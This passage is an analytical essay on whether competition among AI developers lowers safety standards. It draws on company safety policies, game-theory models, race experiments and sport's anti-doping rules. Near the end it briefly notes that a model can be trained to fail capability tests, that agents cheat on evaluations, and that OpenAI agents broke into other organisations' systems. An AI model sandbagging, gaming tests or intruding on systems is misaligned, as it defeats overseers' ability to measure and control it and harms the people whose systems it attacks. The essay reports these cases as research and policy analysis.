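Two leading developers have stated in writing that their rivals influence their safety standards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the safeguards the company requires for models with dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI research. For example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it could help someone with basic technical training create a known biological threat.

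Under one clause, if OpenAI can rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a model with such abilities but without comparable safeguards, "then we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

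The reasoning is that safeguards on one model achieve less when attackers can use an equally capable model that has none. This makes some sense for deliberate misuse but less for accidents. A rival's careless agents do not make OpenAI's own agents any less likely to break into somebody's servers, so any harm OpenAI's agents cause adds to the harm caused by the rival's.

The third condition also allows standards to fall. Suppose three developers' safeguards score 10, 10 and 3. If both careful developers had this clause, each could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the third, although the condition about overall risk might stop them earlier. Even without the clause, OpenAI takes rivals into account, since its internal safety group considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. But permission to lower standards isn't evidence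 that OpenAI has lowered them.

In February 2026 Anthropic changed its central promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause if it could not introduce adequate safeguards before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced this commitment with two sets of measures. It plans to carry out the first whatever other companies do. It recommends the second, more ambitious set to the whole industry, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

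Anthropic attributed the change to "a collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It said this situation "has not yet arisen", so it weakened its promise because it expected a race to the bottom, not because a particular rival had released something dangerous. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive's remark to TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

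Competition was only one of the reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for the new policy. It also said that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had been slow to act. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for any single company to put in place. The research organisation RAND, for instance, had described the highest level of protection against theft of a model as "currently not possible". A developer without rivals would have run into the same technical limits. Anthropic also reported that it had introduced its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons on its own and at reasonable cost, so competition had not yet made those safeguards too expensive.

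In the new policy, Anthropic makes two promises that depend on its competitors. If it clearly leads with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their standard, delaying if necessary. The second promise fits the assurance game, in which a player holds back when confident that the others will too. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is level with Anthropic or close behind, which is when the pressure to race is greatest. For other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing".

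These documents are good evidence that both companies see rivals' conduct as a reason to accept lower standards than they would otherwise set. They are weaker evidence of what the companies actually do, and a company that wanted more freedom for other reasons could conveniently cite competition instead.

Some aggregator sites circulate unsourced figures for how much developers have shortened their safety testing, which are not worth repeating. A figure is usable only if its source identifies the model, the two periods compared, what counted as testing and who measured it. Shorter or less frequent testing is also not always worse. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. OpenAI now relies partly on automated tests that suit frequent releases, and experts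 check these with slower investigations.

### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. In a Delphi study, participants see one another's anonymous reasons and can revise their answers in later rounds. Competitive dynamics received an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, which put it at the top of the list, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

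The experts estimated a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no additional measures. With pragmatic, cost-effective measures, their estimate fell to about 7%. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, so financial losses alone could qualify.

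Saeri and colleagues stress that the percentages are averages of personal beliefs. Each expert also had to imagine what the pragmatic measures would be. The study cannot show that competition lowers safety standards, because its definition of competitive dynamics already included an increased risk that racing developers release unsafe systems, and the experts were judging how bad such a race would be. When each expert could choose three top concerns from the whole list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices.

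### A race to the top

Competition can also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take much more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Amodei runs Anthropic, which benefits from this story, and he gives no figures for the effect. He also accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". He writes that something similar happens with customers, but only sometimes, which would fit Frank's argument about things that are hard to see. A job candidate can question a company's researchers, while most customers have little idea how it tests its models.

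Rivals' documents support part of his account. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy in September 2023. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and credits a framework by Meta, the owner of Facebook, for some of its criteria. Anthropic also says that some companies have introduced filters against biological weapons similar to its own. This claim is more significant, because filters cost money to build and run, while a written framework is easy to copy. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require safety frameworks, so new ones are weaker evidence of voluntary imitation. Imitation could also spread weaker commitments, now that two leading developers have made theirs depend partly on what rivals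 do.

Incidents can also push standards up. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced stronger monitoring and security in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). That is a large expense for a company in the middle of a race, and OpenAI accepted it without waiting for its rivals to do the same. OpenAI was also responding to early signs that its next model, Astra, would reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached it and needed stronger safeguards.

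This kind of correction comes only after outsiders have suffered the damage, and a company has less reason to spend money on safeguards if an incident stays secret. OpenAI itself does not seem to have thought that such lessons would be enough. On 9 September, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) described its appeals for outside help in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. In November, the company proposed shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*, but it also defended competition, which it credited with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

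Adopters would face less pressure if cautious firms did about as well as fast ones. The programmer studies offer some indirect support for this. The company that doubled its output put no limits on the use of its AI tools, yet it needed ten months to reach that target and gained little in its older code. In a field study cited by He and colleagues, experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI. If rivals' gains are this slow and uneven, a firm that spends a few months on safeguards may lose less than its managers fear. But developers' gains grew as they used AI more, so a firm that starts late may also benefit late. To measure how much delay harms firms, researchers would have to follow fast and slow adopters for several years and include those that closed, because a survey of surviving firms would leave out any that failed because they were cautious.

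## When rivals restrain themselves without an enforcer

Anthropic has promised to match its competitors' safety standards if it has strong evidence that all of them are careful. If enough companies did the same, they might hold one another back without a regulator. Each would stay slow because it could see the others were slow and knew they would speed up if it did. The model with *r*, *p* and *h* cannot show whether this would work, because its rivals decide only once.

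The heads of two leading AI developers have said they would welcome mutual restraint. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

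In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the precipice*, an early model of such a race. Several teams each choose once how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's choice determines the chance of disaster. More teams, more hostility between them, and better information about one another's capabilities can each increase the danger. For example, a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners. But the teams cannot respond to one another's choices, so the model cannot show whether one team's restraint would lead the others to slow down.

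### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that respond to each other continuously. Each firm chooses a development speed from zero to one and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past development. Safety research that neither firm controls moves a safety threshold forward at a constant speed *g*, which is slower than the firms' top speed.

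There is no risk of disaster as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk stays the same or rises as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it. Until then, each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit by α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it by a smaller amount, β. Both firms' profits therefore grow when they advance together.

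The paper compares two patterns of behaviour. In *racing*, both firms always develop at top speed. In *pacing*, firms that are level with each other move along the threshold at speed *g*. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety research catches up. If one firm is behind, it develops at top speed while the leader decides whether to wait.

To compare the two, suppose that both firms start on the threshold with a profit of 1 a year, and let *r* now stand for the rate at which they discount future profits. A stream of profit that grows at a constant rate is worth 1 divided by the discount rate minus the growth rate. When both firms pace, profits grow at *g*(α − β), so each firm's future profits are worth

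1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)).

When both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but a disaster may end them. A constant yearly risk of disaster, λ, reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would, so racing is worth

1 / (*r* + λ − (α − β)).

If the real risk rises as the firms race ahead, λ is the constant risk that would make racing worth the same amount. Fudenberg and Koh call this the *effective hazard*. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if its denominator is no larger, which simplifies to

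λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth that the firms give up by pacing. For example, if *g* = 0.5, α = 0.10 and β = 0.06, the extra growth is 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.06) = 0.02, so pacing pays at least as well as racing if the effective hazard is 2% a year or more.

There is a second cutoff at (1 − *g*)α, which is 5% in this example. Above it, a firm with a small lead on the threshold gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Slowing down costs the leader growth of (1 − *g*)α. The term β drops out because the rival's progress reduces the leader's profit either way. With a discount rate of 5%, the values in multiples of current yearly profit are:

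| Effective hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 33.3 | Racing only |
| 2% | 33.3 | 33.3 | Racing and pacing |
| 3% | 25 | 33.3 | Racing and pacing |
| 6% | 14.3 | 33.3 | Pacing only |

In the middle region, the firms are in an assurance game. Both would do better if both paced, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down until a determined rival catches up earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit flow, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The loss is only about 1.5%, but that is enough to make the leader race if it expects its rival to race anyway.

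In the lowest region, both firms earn more by racing, so they are not in a trap. The public may see this differently, because a constant hazard of 1.9% a year adds up to a 17% chance of disaster within ten years. Firms with these payoffs would still race at that hazard, because a disaster costs them only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took account of the losses to society.

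### Why faster safety research does not end the race

Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive, because firms that move along the threshold can grow faster. In the example, if *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, one cutoff falls from 2% to 0.4% and the other from 5% to 1%. If the risk jumps to a fixed level as soon as a firm crosses the threshold, fast enough safety research makes racing unstable.

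But if the risk starts at zero and rises in proportion to the gap, the effective hazard falls along with the cutoffs. With *g* at 0.9 instead of 0.5, racing firms pull away from the threshold only a fifth as fast. They give up a fifth as much by slowing down, but their risk also rises more slowly. So if the risk rises gently enough with the gap, racing remains stable even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can. Pacing may be stable too, and then the outcome still depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

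The model also assumes that both firms know where the threshold is, but Anthropic has reported that it often cannot tell from its tests whether an AI model has crossed a danger threshold. If two developers put the threshold in different places, one could believe it was pacing while the other saw it as racing and sped up in response.

### Hidden capability

So far, each firm has seen its rival's progress immediately. But AI developers use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, *L*, between developing a model and releasing it. Until the release, the rival cannot see the model, and the model affects neither profits nor risk.

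A firm that secretly develops at top speed while its rival keeps to speed *g* can build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before the rival notices. The rival can then race too, but the lead remains. The threat of a race deters cheating only if the cheater would profit less from this lead than it would lose once pacing ends.

The paper's formula gives the longest lag that pacing can survive. With the numbers above and a risk that is the same at any distance beyond the threshold, this limit is about 1.1 years when the hazard is 2.1%, 5.6 years at 2.5%, and almost 12 years at 3%. Above the second cutoff, 5%, pacing can survive any lag. Secrecy therefore undermines pacing most when the firms only slightly prefer it to racing. Racing together is stable with any lag, although the paper uses a weaker test of stability for this case.

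The assumption that unreleased models are harmless does not fit the incidents of 2026, when internal OpenAI models broke into other organisations' systems. If hidden models also put the firms' own profits at risk, racing in secret would be less attractive, but it would still be more dangerous for outsiders than that assumption implies. To shorten the lag, Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing internal progress, for example through an *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access inside the company.

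In *Racing to Ruin*, published two months earlier, more openness can make things worse. Firms in that model either develop at top speed or stop for good, and each learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. Endless racing makes disaster certain, yet it is a stable outcome if the delays are long enough, because a firm that stopped would fall behind for a long time before its rival found out and stopped too.

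Each firm may also suspect that its rival is of a kind that will never stop. In one example, a firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. The results depend on the average delay, which the model measures in arbitrary units of time:

- If the delay is longer than about 2.3 units, both firms can agree on a moment to stop and keep to it.
- If the delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, they race until disaster.
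- If the delay is shorter than about 0.56 units, stopping becomes possible again.

When news of a rival's actions travels moderately fast, each firm loses little by racing until it confirms that the other has stopped, so neither stops. When news travels faster still, a firm can risk stopping first, because a willing rival will soon learn of it and follow. In the September model, where firms can slow down and speed up again, faster news never makes pacing harder. A small improvement in openness is therefore most likely to backfire when stopping is hard to reverse and trust is low.

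### Models in which competition wins

Other models give less reason to expect restraint. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. As the industry splits into more firms, they move resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though each expects to lose from the arrival of AGI.

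Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe affects a firm whether or not it is in the market, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". As an invented example, suppose a race among its rivals exposes a company to an expected loss of 30. Joining the race raises that loss to 33 but also gives the company a chance of winning that is worth 7. The company is then better off racing (−26) than staying out (−30), even though it would lose nothing if nobody raced.

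In both this model and the two by Fudenberg and Koh, all firms suffer the catastrophe, but this has opposite effects. When firms can respond to each other, each is partly protected because its rival also wants to avoid the catastrophe. When firms decide only once and expect the others to race, the shared danger gives them little reason to hold back, because staying out does not avert the catastrophe. But even in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that can convincingly commit to going slowly leads its rivals to slow down too.

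*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls similar conditions a "suicide region", in which firms invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by it. The paper assumes that the winner gets a large prize and later firms get little. In its model, when firms check one another's research, the race slows during the development phase, but the final "breakout" stage becomes less stable.

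*AI Safety and Competition*, a working paper by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (Toulouse School of Economics, 2026), examines a different decision, whether to release a system now or test it first. The model has two firms and two periods. A firm that releases early learns whether its system is safe and can withdraw it if not. If the system is safe, the firm keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives later.

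Suppose, for example, that the two banks' loan agents come from the same developer, so either both are safe or both are unsafe, with a 20% chance that they are unsafe. A bank that has the market to itself for a year earns 1 if its agent is safe and pays 4.5 in liability if it is not. A year of testing would show whether the agents are safe, and the second year counts as much as the first. Launching alone in the first year earns an average of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4.5 = −0.1, so if the banks decided together, they would both test first.

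Now suppose that a bank that launches a year before its rival keeps 60% of the market instead of half. The extra tenth is worth 0.08 on average, because the agent is safe in 80% of cases. If the other bank waits, a bank that launches gains 0.08 but loses 0.1, so it does better to wait. If the other bank launches, the two split the first year's business, and launching loses only 0.05. That is less than the 0.08 a bank would lose by arriving late, so it does better to launch too. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by the "fear of missing out". If the early bank kept 70% of the market, the advantage would be worth 0.16, so each bank would launch whatever the other did.

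The first case is an assurance game and the second a prisoner's dilemma, and they differ only in how much of the market the early bank keeps. Early release is more tempting when firms use similar technology because, if one firm's system is safe, its rival's probably is too, and the two will compete for customers. Choi and colleagues give several reasons why early AI developers may keep an advantage, including user data and switching costs. Better internal models may also speed up work on the next ones. If so, a hidden lead could keep growing, which would make secret racing more profitable than in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where both firms always have the same top speed.

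In the Toulouse model, firms can also be too cautious. If tests are unreliable and the systems are similar, each firm may wait for the other to release first so it can learn from the result. Both then hold back even when they would earn more in total by releasing at once. Whether competition makes firms release too early or too late therefore depends on how good the tests are, how large the early advantage is, and how likely the systems are to be unsafe.

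### What one developer can achieve alone

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much a single careful developer could reduce the risk of catastrophe. In the model, three developers each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to research into more capable AI. The race runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Finishing earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one developer destroys everything all three hope to earn.

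| | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **All three race** | 18 months | 75% |
| **A common rule sets everyone's speed** | 69 months | 6% |

If only one developer slows to the speed the common rule would set, the other two slow down only partly, cutting their research share from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would bring. A voluntary promise by all three to keep to that speed would not last, because each would gain by speeding up again.

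Gan measures that temptation by how much an extra month's delay must lower the industry's total hazard before a developer accepts it. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough, but a racing developer requires 8.3. Of these 8.3 points, 0.25 come from impatience and 0.5 from the developer counting only a third of the hazard it causes. The remaining 7.5 come from the contest for the prize.

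The calculation also suggests that safety work alone has limited effect in a race. If every developer raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%, partly because developers would respond by racing faster. If they also followed a common rule on speed, it would fall to about 4%. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety audits. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race because it lets each company set its own speed.

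These results illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on research. That choice partly explains the contest's large role. When he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule reduces it only to 3.8%. In that case, the contest accounts on average for 44% of the difference between racing and the rule, compared with 65% in the main case.

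Gan finds that promises fail, while Fudenberg and Koh find that they can hold, mainly because Gan's developers choose one research share and keep it throughout, so nobody can punish a cheater by speeding up later. Real developers can change their plans within months, as several did in 2026, which favours the models in which firms can respond to each other. But those models have only two firms, and the September version assumes that each can see the other's progress with a known lag. With more companies and uncertain progress, it is harder to tell who broke a promise, and racing in response would punish the careful companies along with the cheater.

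In Gan's model, sharing discoveries could also remove the temptation without a rule. If every developer immediately published its discoveries about capability, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full risk of its own research. Developers would then choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. Gan notes that real releases come late and leave out private research. Published discoveries would also reach foreign rivals, which the model does not include.

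### An experiment with 338 people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants on Prolific, a website for online studies, and paired them to play rival technology companies. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. A Safe player earned 1 point against a Safe opponent and 0.6 against an Unsafe one. An Unsafe player earned 2.4 points against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and if the players tied, they shared the points.

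Choosing Unsafe also exposed players who won or tied to a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a game of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 points each if the maximum risk is 10%, 27 if it is 60% and 7 if it is 90%. The game resembles an adoption trap in the 60% and 90% groups, because both players do better if both always choose Safe, but a player who chooses Unsafe just once against an opponent who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize and can expect about 100 points. There is no trap in the 10% group, since players do slightly better if both always choose Unsafe than if both always choose Safe.

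Before collecting data, the researchers registered the hypotheses that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60% and that their general willingness to take risks would predict their choices. The results supported neither hypothesis. According to the paper's regressions and effect sizes, players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often than the others, although one caption states the opposite.

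The findings about rivalry come from analyses that the researchers had not planned. The clearest finding is that players tended to copy their opponent's last choice. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was in an average position, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. This pattern is expected in an assurance game, but it also fits simple retaliation.

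The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis excluded each player's first choice. In a simpler analysis that ignored the players' previous choices, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. In the preregistered type of analysis, which allows for differences between pairs, the effects of the opponent's choice and of position both narrowly missed significance.

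The game also differs from the race it represents. Its setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's models both sides have a reason to hold back because a disaster would hurt them both. Players saw each other's choices and positions after every round, so the experiment did not test what happens when rivals can hide their capabilities. They could not negotiate, and they played for small sums over a few minutes, without the colleagues, investors and regulators who influence a company's decisions.

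### The same game with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the game with seven language models as players. Fernández Domingos and Han were among the co-authors. The study kept the original rules for two players and added races with three, four and five players.

The researchers used 41 test questions to check whether the models understood the game. Some models recalled the rules well but lost track of the players' positions or miscalculated their expected winnings. Giving a model the correct arithmetic or relabeling the two choices could change how it played, even though the game was the same. A model's choice of Safe may therefore reflect the wording of the instructions more than any concern about risk.

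The models did not share a strategy. Two that chose Unsafe about equally often could respond quite differently to an opponent's move or to falling behind. Unsafe play also did not rise steadily with the number of players. This is weak evidence against the theory that more firms make a race more dangerous, because some models tracked the game poorly. For the same reason, language models are not yet a reliable substitute for people in testing the theory. Pham and colleagues describe their results as exploratory and limited to the models and instructions they tested.

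## Deciding what the rule forbids

In the models, restraint is a speed or a share of computing power, so every firm knows exactly what it means. Rivals making a real agreement have to write down what it forbids. If the banks only promise not to use loan agents "before they are safe", each bank can decide for itself what "safe" means. Sport has faced the same problem for decades, and anyone drafting a rule for AI can learn from how its solutions have failed.

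### The Prohibited List

WADA can ban a substance or method that meets two of three criteria. The Canadian anti-doping organisation CCES lists these as the potential to enhance performance, an actual or potential health risk, and a violation of the "spirit of sport". The new edition of WADA's rulebook, the *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), keeps all three.

Because two criteria are enough, WADA can ban a substance that does not improve performance. It bans cannabis during competition mainly because it considers the drug a health risk and contrary to the spirit of sport, and its advisers found little evidence that the drug improves performance in most sports. Caffeine does improve performance, but WADA removed it from the list in 2004. Some athletes sleep in tents filled with low-oxygen air, which makes the body produce more red blood cells, as some banned drugs do. WADA's ethics panel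 judged in 2006 that the tents violated the spirit of sport, but WADA decided not to ban them.

People can reasonably disagree about each of these decisions. But under the 2027 rules in the New Zealand Sport Integrity Commission's *The Prohibited List and Therapeutic Use Exemptions*, an athlete cannot challenge a listing by arguing that the substance is not a health risk or does not enhance performance. WADA debates the vague criteria when it draws up the list, so a hearing only has to decide whether the athlete used something on it.

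To get a therapeutic use exemption, an athlete has to show that the drug treats a diagnosed condition, that no permitted treatment would work, and that the drug is unlikely to improve performance beyond a return to normal health. Teams and athletes can abuse these exemptions. In 2018 a British parliamentary committee concluded that the cycling team Sky had used a powerful corticosteroid, for which a rider had an exemption, to prepare him for the Tour de France rather than to treat a medical need. The rider and the team denied it, and the committee accepted that they had not broken WADA's rules.

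A list cannot name drugs that have not been invented yet, so WADA's *Prohibited List 2026* includes two catch-all rules. One bans any drug that no government health authority has approved for human treatment, unless another part of the list covers it. The other extends many of the listed classes to substances with a similar chemical structure or biological effect. Around 2000, a chemist supplied athletes with THG, a steroid that tests did not detect. The list at the time did not name THG, but it banned related substances, so officials could punish THG users once they had a test.

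### A limit that became a target

Cycling tried to limit a quantity in the body instead of banning an act. Haematocrit is the share of blood made up of red cells, usually between 40% and 50% in men. In the 1990s many professional cyclists raised theirs with EPO, a hormone that makes the body produce more red cells, which carry more oxygen to the muscles. EPO was already banned, but officials had no approved test for it until 2000. In 1997 the International Cycling Union set a haematocrit limit of 50% for men and 47% for women. A rider above the limit had to stop racing for about two weeks. The union presented the suspension as a health measure, because thick blood can clot, and not as a punishment for doping.

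Riders bought small centrifuges to measure their own blood, took EPO until they were just below the 50% limit, and diluted their blood with salt water before a check. In its 2012 decision against Lance Armstrong, the US Anti-Doping Agency described testimony that a team doctor had smuggled a bag of saline past an inspector under his coat so that Armstrong could pass the check.

The limit also changed who benefited from doping. A rider who raised a natural haematocrit of 42% to 49.5% had 18% more red cells in each litre of blood, while one who started at 48% could gain only 3%. A few riders were naturally above 50% and needed a certificate to race.

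Even so, the limit probably prevented some of the most dangerous doping. Bjarne Riis, who won the 1996 Tour de France and later admitted using EPO, was nicknamed "Mr 60 per cent" for the supposed share of red cells in his blood. After 1997 a rider with a level that high had to hide it from the inspectors. A limit like this can work tolerably well if most of the harm occurs above it, but it works badly if the aim is to stop the act itself, because everyone below the limit appears to be complying.

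### Swimsuits and shoes

Equipment is easier to regulate because officials can see it. In 2008 and 2009 swimmers wore suits made partly or wholly of polyurethane, which reduced drag and helped them float. They set 43 world records at the 2009 world championships alone. From January 2010 the international federation allowed only textile suits and limited how much of the body they could cover. The federation checks designs before manufacturers sell them, and a referee can see what a swimmer is wearing, so officials can enforce the rule without investigating what swimmers do outside competition.

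In 2020 World Athletics limited the soles of road-running shoes to a thickness of 40 millimetres and allowed only one rigid plate in each shoe. After Derara Hurisa finished first in the Vienna marathon the next year, officials measured his soles at 50 millimetres and disqualified him.

Manufacturers design shoes right up to the 40-millimetre limit and look for better foam, much as cyclists used EPO to raise their haematocrit to the 50% limit. Designing to the limit matters less with shoes, because a 40-millimetre shoe is legal, does its wearer no comparable harm and is available to other runners. Making violations easy to see solves the problem of detection, but rule-makers still have to set the limit in the right place.

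### The case for permitting enhancement

In *Why we should allow performance enhancing drugs in sport* (2004), Savulescu, Foddy and Clayton argued that sport should ban only unsafe drugs. They wanted the whole rule to be something like the haematocrit limit. An athlete can raise his haematocrit with EPO, an altitude tent or a stay in the mountains, and some people are born with a high one. If a level is safe, they saw no reason to care how an athlete reached it. They also argued that testing athletes' health would be easier than testing for a growing number of drugs, and that athletes who no longer had to hide their drug use could get proper medical care. They considered the effort to perform better part of the spirit of sport.

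Their proposal would remove some of the arbitrary distinctions in the present rules, but the competition would continue. Suppose doctors consider ten units of a drug safe, and each additional unit makes an athlete a little faster. An athlete who takes twelve units will beat those who take ten, so officials would still have to look for violations. Athletes who would prefer to take nothing would also have to take ten to keep up.

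A defender of the proposal can rightly answer that athletes already have to train in exhausting and sometimes dangerous ways to keep up. This weakens the complaint about pressure, but it doesn't address the athlete who takes twelve units. Permission works best for drugs that stop helping before they become dangerous, and many drugs, including EPO, keep helping at dangerous doses. Little is also known about the long-term safety of the doses and combinations that healthy athletes would want.

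The Enhanced Games, first held in Las Vegas in May 2026, put part of the proposal into practice. Under medical supervision, athletes could take many drugs that are banned elsewhere, but they did not have to. *Enhanced Games Announces Swimming Events and Prize Money Format* (Folsom, 2026) reported that every competitor would earn money, so their income depended less on rank than in most sports.

The Games showed that some elite athletes will openly enter such a contest if someone pays them. They provide little evidence about safety, because a single event with few athletes cannot reveal harm that takes years to appear. Fast times are hard to interpret. In a time trial that the organisers publicised in 2025, the swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev beat the 50-metre freestyle world record by two hundredths of a second, but he was also wearing a polyurethane suit of the kind banned since 2010.

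Some reactions were hostile. *The Enhanced Games Never Truly Had A Soul* (Blacker, 2026) argued that the event was not really about sport. The Australian Olympic champion Ariarne Titmus joked that the swimmers might as well "put fins on" (*Ariarne Titmus on Enhanced Games*, Frodyma, 2026). Her joke contains a serious objection, because a contest that allows enhancement still has to decide which enhancements would make it a different contest.

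Separate competitions at least let athletes choose between two sets of rules. But banks with careful loan agents have to compete for the same customers as banks with careless ones.

A rule that permits enhancement and limits only the danger suits AI better than it suits sport, because the public gains when AI improves a bank's performance. But experts have not agreed on a safe level for AI, whereas doctors have at least a rough one for haematocrit. Rule-makers therefore have to limit something else, and the main candidates are the computing power used in training, measured capability, particular uses and missing safeguards.

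### Limits on computing power

A rule on *compute*, the computing power used to train or run AI models, resembles the limit on shoe soles because it restricts a physical quantity that a developer knows before training begins. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer then has to assess and reduce the risks. California's 2025 law on frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

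Like the haematocrit limit, a compute threshold is only a proxy for the danger, so a developer can stay just below it and seek capability in other ways, such as training a small model on a large one's answers or letting a finished model reason for longer on each question. Compute and capability can also diverge when nobody is trying to evade the rule. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its less capable predecessor, GPT-4.5.

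A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today could be matched with a tenth as many in a little over two years, which would put its developer far below the threshold. Lowering the threshold every year would keep dangerous models covered, but it would also bring in more and more small developers. Compute is therefore a better guide to which developers regulators should examine than to what is safe.

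### Limits on measured capability

A rule can instead apply when tests show that a model has dangerous abilities, as the OpenAI and Anthropic safety policies do. This is closer to the real concern, and developers can't avoid it by training more efficiently. But a developer can lower a model's score by giving it poor instructions, few tools or little time during the test. It could even train the model to fail the test questions without removing the underlying ability.

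Scores can also be too high. The US standards agency NIST reviewed records of earlier agent tests and found that agents had solved some tasks with information they would not have had in the realistic setting. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, looks for models that break a test's rules without being prompted to cheat. It treats its figures for such cheating as lower bounds because the automated monitor that reads the transcripts may miss cases.

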